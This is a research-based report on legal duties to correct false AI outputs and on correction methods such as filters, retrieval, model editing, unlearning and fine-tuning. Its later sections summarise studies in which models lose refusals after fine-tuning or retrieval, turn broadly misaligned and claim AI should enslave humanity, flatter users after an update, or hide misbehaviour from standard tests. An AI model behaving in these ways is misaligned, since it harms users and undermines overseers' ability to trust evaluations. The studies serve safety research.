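*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House budget office, gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. It sets no minimum accuracy score and relies mainly on documents. Vendors must supply a usage policy, a description of the model or system, user guidance and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more where the use calls for it, including accuracy test results. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

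Individual agencies have turned these principles into more specific duties. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), which has the same title as the memorandum, contains a contract clause on "repeated or systemic" inaccuracies. Once the government reports them, the contractor must take reasonable corrective measures at its own expense and within an agreed time. These may include configuration changes or additional training, so the clause allows for changes to the model's weights but does not require them.

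The same clause requires the contractor to give advance written notice of material changes, including changes to training data sources, that are reasonably likely to affect the factuality, neutrality or safety of the answers the government uses. Additional training on corrected facts could well qualify, since it is meant to affect factuality. The contractor may therefore have to give advance notice of a correction that the department itself demanded. The contractor must also verify every year that the system still complies. The listed tests cover bias, accuracy and ambiguous questions, so the annual check would not repeat the parts of a safety evaluation that deal with weapons or with agents that don't follow instructions.

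The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, imposes a less strict accuracy duty on contractors. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency's final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually. The government can run its own tests for truthfulness and safety, and can suspend use of the model at any time. The contractor must report, within seven calendar days, a material change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. This rule gives contractors a practical reason to retest a model after correcting it, because they can hardly comply without checking whether the correction had either effect.

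These rules are in force. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the GSA clause took effect on October 19, 2026, with formal rulemaking still to follow. On October 20 the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials template contract language for the two principles. The accompanying memo describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory but lets officials adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

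### False claims about accuracy

Companies that sell to private customers in the United States still face the general law against deceptive advertising. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law nationally, accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text. The FTC issued its final order in August 2025, barring Workado from making claims about the accuracy of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence.

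Texas used its own consumer law to challenge an accuracy claim about medical software. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In a September 2024 settlement, the company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it defined and calculated any such figure it used in its marketing.

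Neither case required the seller to improve its model. A company can comply with the law on deceptive claims by withdrawing an advertisement, without changing the model version it tested. An accurate claim can also become misleading if the facts change and the company keeps repeating a figure it measured against old information.

### A dose that has since changed

Suppose the recommended maximum dose of a drug was 40 mg a day when a developer trained and tested its model. Medical authorities have since cut the maximum to 20 mg, but the model still answers 40 mg.

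In the EU, Article 15 will not cover this answer if it comes from a general chatbot. But a dose-calculation tool sold to hospitals is likely to be a medical device. If device law requires an outside body to assess it, the tool counts as high-risk, and Article 15 will apply from August 2028 unless the tool dates from before then and its design has not changed significantly since. The Commission can limit the Act's requirements where a product's own safety law protects people equally well.

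Even then, the declared accuracy may hide the problem. Say the tool answered 1,940 of 2,000 test questions correctly, and its instructions for use declare 97%. With the new dose in the answer key, it gets 1,939 right, or 96.95%. The score has barely changed, although the one new error could seriously harm a patient. If the authorities revised 5% of the doses and the tool kept giving the old ones, its score would fall to about 92%, and the provider would have a much clearer problem under Article 15. The provider would not necessarily have to retrain the tool, because the Act generally lets a provider bring a non-compliant system into line, disable it, withdraw it or recall it.

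A Chinese company offering the model to the public would have to take steps to improve its accuracy, but the Measures set no deadline for correcting this dose. If the authorities treated the answer as illegal false information, the company would have to stop it promptly and then correct the model, perhaps by further training. A hospital that used the model only internally would fall outside the Measures.

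In the United States, the answer would depend on the customer. A federal agency with a clause like the Energy Department's could demand a correction if the model kept giving outdated doses, though a single wrong answer might not count as "repeated or systemic". Under the GSA clause, the contractor could argue that it had made reasonable efforts. A private hospital could not rely on either clause, but if the seller had advertised "always current" doses, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. The seller could make that claim much more accurate by having the model read the current dosing guideline before each answer, without changing its weights.

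## Choosing how to correct a model

Most of these legal duties let the developer decide how to correct a false statement. Suppose a chatbot gives 1970 as the birth year of Anna Berg, an invented politician, when the right year is 1985. Without changing the weights, the developer could block the answer, add the right year to the model's instructions, or give the model a document that contains it. The developer could also change the weights by editing the one fact, unlearning some training data, fine-tuning the model or retraining it. Corrections that change the model more generally invalidate more of the earlier test results, but a correction outside the weights can also make a model less safe.

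### Output filters

An output filter is a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it. It might block any answer that contains both "Anna Berg" and "1970", or use a second model to recognise claims about her age. A developer can write a simple filter in hours.

Simple filters tend to be too narrow or too broad. The filter for Berg would miss the phrase "born the year after the first Moon landing". The developer could close such gaps by blocking her name, and OpenAI seems to have done something similar. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write certain names. The names included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, who had both complained publicly that ChatGPT invented accusations against them. The block applied to the name, so it also stopped answers about anyone else called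 Brian Hood, and it could interrupt harmless tasks such as summarising a document containing the name.

noyb's objection that a filter hides false data without correcting it matters most when other companies run the same model, because they may run it without the filter. The CNIL, which accepts robust filters as a second-best remedy, expects the model's provider to ensure that whoever deploys the model has the filter in place. The EDPB's draft calls for regular checks that such measures work.

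Adding a filter leaves nearly all earlier test results valid, because the model keeps the same abilities and a filter that only blocks text cannot add a harmful answer. The developer mainly needs to test how many legitimate answers the filter blocks and what happens when it stops an agent halfway through a job.

### Changed instructions

The developer can add "Anna Berg was born in 1985" to the instructions that the model reads before every conversation. This takes minutes and handles reworded questions better than a filter, because the model can use the year to work out her age or answer in French.

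But models don't always follow instructions. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) told models to answer only from the documents supplied, but the models frequently added information from their own weights. Ten thousand corrections would also be a lot of text for a model to process before every conversation. And if the instructions list corrected biographies, a user who gets the model to recite them can see who complained.

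An instruction to the model is legally similar to a filter, but the developer would find it harder to show that users cannot get around it. Evaluation results about the model's underlying abilities remain valid, but its honesty may change, and so may its refusals, as they did on Anthropic's chat site. One sentence correcting a birth year will probably change little, while an instruction to admit uncertainty about people could change the model's answers about everyone.

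### Retrieval

In a retrieval system, a search program finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and gives them to the model along with the question. To correct Berg's birth year, the developer changes one entry in the collection, and the model can use it in the next answer. The model can calculate her age from the entry and today's date, and a namesake can have a separate entry. The CNIL notes that it is technically feasible to enforce people's rights on such a collection, and much harder to do so on a model's weights.

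The correction fails if the search misses the entry or returns the namesake's, or if the model doesn't use the retrieved text. Retrieval also helps less for someone like Holmen, because there may be no document to find. The model must then answer that it doesn't know.

Retrieval can also weaken a model's refusals. An and colleagues, working at Bloomberg and two universities, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without retrieval. With retrieval, each model received the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant. An automatic classifier judged whether the answers were safe. Eight of the 11 models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories in which it gave them rose from seven to all 16.

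Harmful documents explain only a small part of this. About 95% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer to the question, and Llama-3-8B gave 82% of its unsafe answers when using such sets. In one case, a model turned a document about police using GPS trackers into advice on using GPS to escape pursuit. The researchers suspect that refusals don't carry over to requests to summarise sources because safety training covers plain questions better. Even one document could noticeably change behaviour, but the effect varied a great deal between models. With harmless documents, GPT-4o's unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to 11.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

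A follow-up, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), separated the possible causes by asking five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a set that included the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with random harmless documents. All five models gave harmful responses most often when a document contained the answer and least often with random documents, so longer input alone does not explain the effect. Documents on the same topic made little difference to three models or even reduced their harmful responses, but made Qwen 2.5 noticeably more harmful. Llama 3.1 answered 6.4% of the harmful questions correctly without documents, 41.3% when a document contained the answer, and 4.3% with related documents.

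Both studies used models that are now old, and the follow-up used only small ones, so the figures may not apply to current products. But the studies do show that a developer can't assume refusal results still hold after adding retrieval without checking. How much needs checking depends on the scope of the correction. If the system searches a small curated collection only when someone asks about a named person, a question about explosives reaches the model just as it did in the original tests, but a general web search changes the conditions for almost every question.

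An agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks may still have "1970" in them if it copied it before the developer corrected the source. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing later entries based on a bad one.

### Model editing

Model editing changes selected weights directly so that the model gives a different answer about one fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a well-known editing method, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find out where GPT-2 XL recalled facts, they gave it sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled its internal signals for the name, which tended to stop it from answering "Seattle". They then restored the signals one at a time. The answer was especially likely to return when they restored signals in the middle layers at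 the last piece of the name.

ROME treats part of one such layer as a store of keys and values. A key $k$ is a list of numbers that represents the subject, here Anna Berg. The layer multiplies it by a table of weights $W$, and the result $v = Wk$ is a value that carries facts about her. To change a fact, ROME looks for new weights $\hat W$ that turn her key $k_*$ into a corrected value $v_*$ and disturb the other stored pairs as little as possible:

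$$\min_{\hat W}\;\lVert \hat W K - V\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The columns of $K$ are the existing keys, and those of $V$ are their values. The solution is a single formula:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}$$

The term $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the value the developer wants and the one the layer now produces. The matrix $C$ describes which keys the layer commonly handles. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix gives the smallest weight change that makes the layer map $k_*$ to $v_*$. Including $C$ reduces the change's effect on other keys.

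#### Editing a birth year

A toy version of the layer shows how this affects a namesake. Each key has two numbers, and each value is a birth year counted from 1900. Real keys have thousands of numbers, and real values are also lists of numbers. The weights are $W = (70, -10)$ and Berg's key is $(1, 0)$, so the layer returns 70, or 1970. An athlete also named Anna Berg has the similar key $(0.8, 0.6)$. For her, the layer returns $0.8 \times 70 - 0.6 \times 10 = 50$, or 1950, which is correct.

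The developer wants 85 for the politician. Without $C$, the formula gives $\hat W = (85, -10)$. If the developer calculates $C$ from the two women's keys, the formula gives $\hat W = (85, -30)$. Neither calculation includes a third person, whose key is $(0, 1)$.

| Person | Key | Before the edit | Edit without $C$ | Edit with $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | (1, 0) | 1970 | 1985 | 1985 |
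| Athlete | (0.8, 0.6) | 1950 | 1962 | 1950 |
| Third person | (0, 1) | 1890 | 1890 | 1870 |

The smallest change corrects the politician's entry but lowers the athlete's age in the model by 12 years. Taking the athlete's key into account protects her, but shifts the error to someone the developer did not consider. A real layer has far more room to keep information about different people separate, but it also stores far more. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text, where a private person is unlikely to appear.

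Word order also matters. These models process text from left to right, so words after a name cannot affect the signals at the name. "The athlete Anna Berg" can therefore produce a different key from the politician's, but "Anna Berg, the athlete" produces the same key as if the sentence were about the politician. The edited layer then returns the politician's new value, and only later steps in the model can still distinguish the two women.

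Correcting the politician's birth year should also change the age the model gives for her. It will if the model calculates her age from the year, but the weights may also hold a separate association from old articles that called her "the 50-year-old politician". In an example from *ChainEdit* (2025), an edit gives Alice a new father, but the model still names the old father's wife as her mother. The paper proposes using logical rules to find such dependent facts and edit them together. An age needs a rule that includes the current date, since any fixed number will be wrong within a year. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) also lists nearby facts to preserve. For example, when the US president changes, the first lady should change but the capital should not.

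In practice, editing one fact mostly fails to update the facts that depend on it. *SUIT* (2025) reports tests of three methods on 100 single edits about well-known subjects, in which the edited models got only 19% to 26% of the logically implied facts right. Even reversing a sentence can require another edit. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced ROME's successor MEMIT for making many edits at once, notes that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

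#### Whether edits hold

Early papers on model editing reported success rates near 100%, but later tests found much lower ones. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct wrong answers from Llama 2. The edited models then answered 38.5% of the questions correctly on average, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations. Those evaluations had fed the model the correct words as it answered and cut its output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid later mistakes. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, gave the right date but then said that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

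Rewording the questions lowered the edits' success rate less than one might expect, from 38.9% to 35.1% averaged over three models. Getting the models to give a clean answer at all was a larger problem.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) suspected that edits merely tie a name to a new word, so in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* they tested nine methods on two models and four sets of facts. After one edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the model also tended to say "English" when asked to complete a sentence about what her mother tongue is *not*. On one set of facts, Llama 3 edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98% of ordinary prompts and 69% of negated ones. Liu and colleagues overstate the result when they describe a collapse on all four sets, because on one of them Llama 3 gave the new answer to fewer than 10% of negated prompts with every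 method.

In their reverse experiment, they edited Llama 3 with negative statements, such as that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English. On the first set of facts, the edited model answered ordinary questions with the denied word 82% of the time. A developer who used such an edit to teach a model that Holmen is *not* a murderer might therefore strengthen the link between his name and murder.

#### Many edits in succession

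A popular chatbot might need thousands of edits, each correcting a single fact such as one person's birth year. In Yang and colleagues' tests, average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 successive edits. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found that, in an extreme case, Llama models produced random punctuation after repeated medical edits with MEMIT, while the newer method AlphaEdit preserved most of the models' general ability after 100 edits.

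Newer methods keep working through many more edits. They use running averages from earlier edits to rescale each new one, which keeps the changes small and stops them from interfering with one another. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 20,000 edits to Llama 3. On one set of facts, MEMIT's success rate fell to 0.14%, while their method scored 90.6%, or 88.4% when the questions were reworded. These scores are not directly comparable with Yang and colleagues' because the test questions differ. The new method took about a tenth of a second per edit and largely preserved the model's scores on five language tasks through 30,000 edits.

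Free-text corrections may be harder to make than corrections to simple facts. *ManiEdit* (2026) compared four methods over 500 free-text edits to Qwen 2.5. Two reduced the model's general scores to nearly zero within 100 edits, and a third did so by 500. The fourth, newly proposed method kept the scores within one or two percentage points of the original model's. *HiEdit* (2026), using simple facts, found that most methods caused general scores to drop sharply after 5,000 edits.

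These experiments mostly measure "general ability" with tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or a review is positive. A model could keep its scores on all of them and still refuse fewer harmful requests. The results therefore show that current methods can edit a model without badly damaging its general ability, but not that its earlier safety results still hold. Most of those safety results are probably still informative after a single edit, which Yang and colleagues found to have only minor side effects, but a developer would need new tests after hundreds of edits.

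Editing a model addresses noyb's objection better than a filter does, because the edited weights produce the new answer. Proving that the old answer is gone is still hard, because Hochman and colleagues found that most facts have backup routes through other layers.

### Unlearning

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes two common techniques for making a model unlearn part of its training data. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less probable. Negative preference optimisation trains the model to disfavour the unwanted answers. A developer usually also tries to preserve the model's performance on other data, which unlearning can damage. For instance, teaching a model to refuse too aggressively makes it less useful, according to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025).

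For Berg, the developer would make the model unlearn the articles that contain the wrong year. This removes a false answer but doesn't supply a true one, so it fits a request for erasure better than one for rectification. For Holmen, there seems to be no article to unlearn. The developer could make the model unlearn the chatbot's own false answers, but this would suppress the invention without removing its source.

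Facts that a model has unlearned often come back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test from a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger, who made a model unlearn two groups of facts, then retrained it on one group and asked it about the other. More than 88% of the knowledge in the second group returned, which is strong evidence that the weights had kept it.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment in which retraining on a small amount of harmless, loosely related text brought unlearned material back. The paper suggests that current methods suppress answers without removing the knowledge behind them. *Under the Microscope* found that training on related data undid more of the unlearning than training on unrelated tasks such as arithmetic. It also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, and found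 that even a method built for robustness did not withstand all of these tests. Removed knowledge returned more slowly with the method proposed in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) than with common techniques, but the method still fell short of a model retrained without the data.

A developer who uses unlearning to remove a false statement in January could thus restore it in March by fine-tuning the model for a friendlier tone. The developer needs to check after every later update that the statement has not returned, especially if a court has threatened a fine for each repetition. Unlearning does not yet guarantee that the data is gone, which is the EDPB's condition for using it in place of filters. It also changes weights that produce unrelated answers, so the developer cannot assume that any earlier safety result still holds.

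### Fine-tuning and retraining

To fine-tune a model on Berg's birth year, a developer writes questions about her in many wordings, adds the right answers, and trains the existing model on them. The developer can include examples about her age and her namesake, so the model learns what should change and what should not. A small run may take only hours, though preparing and checking the examples takes longer. Fine-tuning suits cases like Holmen's better than editing does, because the examples can teach the model to say that it doesn't know who someone is.

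Fine-tuning, the remedy noyb wants for Holmen, may leave the old association in the weights, so it doesn't settle whether the false data is gone. It can also change unrelated behaviour. In Yang and colleagues' tests of 1,000 successive corrections, a restricted form of fine-tuning succeeded more often than any other method, but on Llama 3 it preserved only 0.4% of the answers to unrelated questions. Ordinary fine-tuning mixes in other examples to prevent this damage, but safety results from before the correction are still at best a prediction of how the corrected model will behave.

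The developer can remove or correct the articles that give the wrong year and retrain the model, which can take months for a large model. The CNIL prefers this remedy, and it is the only one of the seven that can produce weights that were never trained on the false articles. However, the retrained model can still guess, especially about a birthday that the corrected data mentions only once.

A retrained model is in effect a new model, so the old safety results don't directly apply to it. The developer can still use them to decide which tests to run and which scores to compare.

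### The seven corrections compared

The times below are rough and exclude testing.

| Correction | Time needed | Typical failure | Fit with legal demands | Earlier test results that still hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Hours | Misses rewordings or blocks namesakes | Suits orders to stop a statement; the CNIL accepts it if it is robust and retraining is disproportionate | Nearly all, apart from tests of what the system wrongly blocks |
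| Changed instructions | Minutes | The model ignores them, or the list grows too long | Similar to a filter, but harder to show that it works | Underlying abilities; refusals and honesty need a check |
| Retrieval | Minutes, once the system exists | The search misses the document, or the model ignores it | Good for outdated facts; weaker where no record exists | Results for questions that trigger no search |
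| Model editing | Seconds per fact | Dependent facts lag behind, and namesakes may change | Changes the answer in the weights, but cannot prove the old fact has gone | Probably most after one edit; none safely after hundreds |
| Unlearning | Hours to days | Removed facts return after later training | Closer to erasure than rectification; no guarantee of deletion yet | None without new checks |
| Fine-tuning | Hours to days | Unrelated behaviour changes | noyb requests it, and China's rules name further training | None without new checks |
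| Retraining | Weeks to months | The new model invents another falsehood | The CNIL's preferred remedy where proportionate | None directly |

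## How an update changes behaviour it was not meant to change

A developer who fine-tunes a model to correct Anna Berg's birth year wants to change one answer, but the same weights also produce the model's refusals and its admissions that it doesn't know something. In controlled experiments since 2023, fine-tuning has repeatedly altered such behaviour, sometimes severely. Few of these experiments involved factual corrections, and in the closest ones researchers mostly taught models false facts.

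### Why training on one thing moves another

Fine-tuning reduces a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the training answers a low probability. For each weight, the training program calculates how the loss on the new examples would change if that weight rose slightly. These numbers form the gradient, $g_{\text{new}}$. The program then moves the weights a small step, of size $\eta$, in the direction that reduces the loss.

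Now let $L_{\text{old}}$ measure how badly the model does something else, such as refusing harmful requests, and let $g_{\text{old}}$ be the gradient of that loss. One small training step changes it by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. The correction makes refusals worse if the sum is negative and better if it is positive. The training program doesn't check its effect on refusals, because it is only designed to reduce the loss on the new examples.

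Suppose a model has two weights, with $g_{\text{new}} = (3, 1)$ for Berg's birth year and $g_{\text{old}} = (-1, 2)$ for refusals. The dot product is $-3 + 2 = -1$, so each step raises the refusal loss by $\eta$. If the developer adds refusal examples to the training data and gives both losses equal weight, the combined gradient is $(2, 3)$. The refusal loss then falls by $4\eta$ per step, while the loss on the birth year falls by $9\eta$ instead of $10\eta$. Adding the examples slows learning of the birth year only slightly, but the developer has to know that refusals need protecting. A real model has too many behaviours for the developer to include examples of them all.

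Making a model more accurate may also weaken its refusals. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) studied attention heads, the components that carry information between words, and found that some of the heads involved in inventing facts are also involved in refusing requests. Reducing the activity of those heads made models invent less, but could also make them refuse less reliably. The paper suggests that ordinary fine-tuning accidentally weakens refusals in the same way, though it notes that other researchers attribute the effect to training settings or conflicting gradients.

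*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that testing a model's outputs before an update, however thoroughly, cannot guarantee how the model will behave afterwards. The proof does not establish how often ordinary updates cause harm, which only experiments can show.

### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct, three widely used collections of harmless examples. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about images. The researchers then gave the models harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The table shows the share it graded as highly harmful.

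| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more consistently than others, so a developer who retested only a few categories could miss the problem. Larger training steps generally weakened refusals more. Adding 250 examples of refusals to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better. The rate stayed about four times as high as before fine-tuning.

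In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues tested whether the damage comes from the content of the data or the process of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two small open models on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, repeated each training run five times, and tested the resulting models with 440 unsafe requests. In every case, the fine-tuned models complied with substantially more of the requests than the originals did, although scores varied between otherwise identical runs.

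They then had one of the models, Llama 3.2, answer the same training questions, and trained it on those answers. This did far less damage, and one round of training on its own answers to the Dolly questions even made it slightly safer. The questions and training procedure were the same, so most of the harm came from the unfamiliar content or style of the human-written answers. A developer correcting Berg's birth year could therefore have the model write the training answers, then change only the year.

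Accurate training data can have the same side effect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on correct answers to 6,000 medical questions. Llama 3.1's refusal rate on harmful requests then fell by 19 percentage points. Qwen 3.5 can write out its reasoning before it answers. Its refusal rate fell by 31 points with reasoning switched off and by 9 points with reasoning on, though the 9-point drop could have been due to chance. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and calls them exploratory. The test also had only 35 harmful requests, too few to reliably detect a change much smaller than 20 points in either of the two larger comparisons.

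The correct medical answers did not make either model detectably more inclined to seek resources or influence beyond what its task required, so the damage Kaplan found was limited to refusals.

All these researchers fine-tuned models much as a customer would, mostly without adding safety examples. A developer updating its own product can run its full safety training afterwards, so the figures probably overstate the side effects of a careful correction.

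### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for instance by asserting that AI should enslave humanity. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational material. The misbehaviour therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws.

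*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect and found that training on incorrect advice also causes it. Some of the advice was absurd, such as telling people never to see a doctor, and some was wrong in subtle, technical ways. The subtle errors led to slightly more misbehaviour than the absurd ones. But the size of the effect varies greatly between models. Kaplan cites an experiment on nine open models in which training on insecure code raised the share of misbehaving answers from 0.07% to only 0.68%.

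One explanation is that a model infers from its training examples what kind of author to imitate. Putting security flaws into code without mentioning them is something a malicious person would do, so a model trained on such examples would act more like a malicious person in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this idea by looking for a pattern of internal signals common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data. The pattern already existed in the model before fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout training reduced the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

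The form of the training data also matters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such patterns in a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause broad misbehaviour, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Questions and answers may have more effect because they show the model how an assistant behaves. Correcting a model by training it on ordinary articles might therefore carry less of this risk than training it on questions and answers, but these experiments did not compare the two for factual corrections.

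Some remedies hide the misbehaviour without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three: mixing harmless examples into the bad data, fine-tuning the model on good examples afterwards, and adding instructions during training that ask for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to associate the behaviour with those instructions. Each could make a model look safe on standard tests, but hard-to-predict cues in a prompt could still bring the misbehaviour back.

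Kaplan found that reasoning can also hide such a change. He trained Qwen 3.5 on medical advice, 75% of which was subtly harmful, and compared it with the version he had trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the two gave unselfish answers about equally often. With reasoning off, the version trained on the harmful mix did so 30 percentage points less often, although its weights were the same in both tests. A developer who tested only with reasoning on would have missed the change.

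A developer with an accuracy duty would not knowingly train a model on insecure code or dangerous advice, but it could do so by accident, for example by compiling thousands of dose corrections from an inaccurate source.

### Changes between released versions

Outsiders usually can't see what a company changed in an update, so released products provide better evidence of how behaviour changed than of why. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, is an exception because OpenAI published an explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

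OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model flatter users. In particular, the company had begun rewarding the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. This weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

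OpenAI's automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good before release. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive results. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery, so rerunning them would not have caught the problem. The episode is loosely connected to accuracy duties, since a developer would use fresher data to correct outdated facts, but OpenAI did not single out that data as the cause.

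*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared two generations of four model families that accept both text and images. Twenty-six specialists in attacking AI systems wrote 726 prompts, half of them with images, to draw out harmful answers. The researchers gave the older and newer models the same prompts and had people rate the answers. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that produced any harmful content.

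| Models compared | Older model, with images / text only | Newer model, with images / text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 6.7% / 4.3% | 27.4% / 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | under 3% / under 3% | 19% / 20% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 72% / 63% | 50% / 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 36% / 32% | 35.4% / 33.5% |

Ford and colleagues report that attack success rose by 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. These summary figures don't match the rates listed for each model, which rise by more than 20 percentage points for GPT and barely change for Qwen. In both sets of figures, GPT and Claude became easier to attack and Pixtral became harder, though Claude was still the safest family and Pixtral the least safe.

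The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often. Developers often want fewer needless refusals, so some of the extra harmful answers may be a side effect of an intended change. The comparison is weak evidence about the effects of correcting single facts, because the newer models were new releases that differed from the old ones in many ways. It is more relevant to full retraining, since it shows that a new model can be easier to attack than the one it replaces.

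### Changes under the same name

A developer can also change a model without changing its name. Kaplan describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. The provider was free to assign that name to newer versions, so customers had no guarantee that the model would stay the same.

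A dated version name is supposed to prevent this, but *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reported opposite results from a GPT-4o version dated August 6, 2024. Another model answered tasks using various strategies, such as working step by step, and GPT-4o judged which answers were better. A program then made the winning strategies more likely. Liu measured how much the preferences learned on text tasks affected later learning on tasks that described images, and vice versa. A score of zero means no effect, and anything above about 0.5 is substantial.

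The average effect from text to image tasks was 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026, but the effect was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Liu concluded that OpenAI had updated the model without announcing it. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference, even with only eight runs a month.

But the requests had gone through an intermediary, which could have passed them to a different model. A technical fault could also explain the June result. If GPT-4o's verdicts had failed to reach the program, the strategies would never have changed and the effect would have been exactly zero. Elsewhere in the study, Liu treated a GPT-4o result of all zeros as a data error and excluded it. When Liu repeated the experiment on June 27 by another route, the strong effect returned. OpenAI could have changed the model and then changed it back, but a problem with the first intermediary seems more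 likely. The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI altered a dated version, but better evidence that a customer can get different behaviour under the same version name without being able to tell why.

### Updates that improve safety

Side effects can also be beneficial. Developers sometimes update a model to make it safer, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* classified only 4.8% of the updates it reviewed as mainly about safety or security, but that figure leaves out safety improvements made in larger releases.

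Some safety training carries over to situations very different from the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This training cut the models' misbehaviour to about zero on a test that placed the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. Documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act, and why, and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits.

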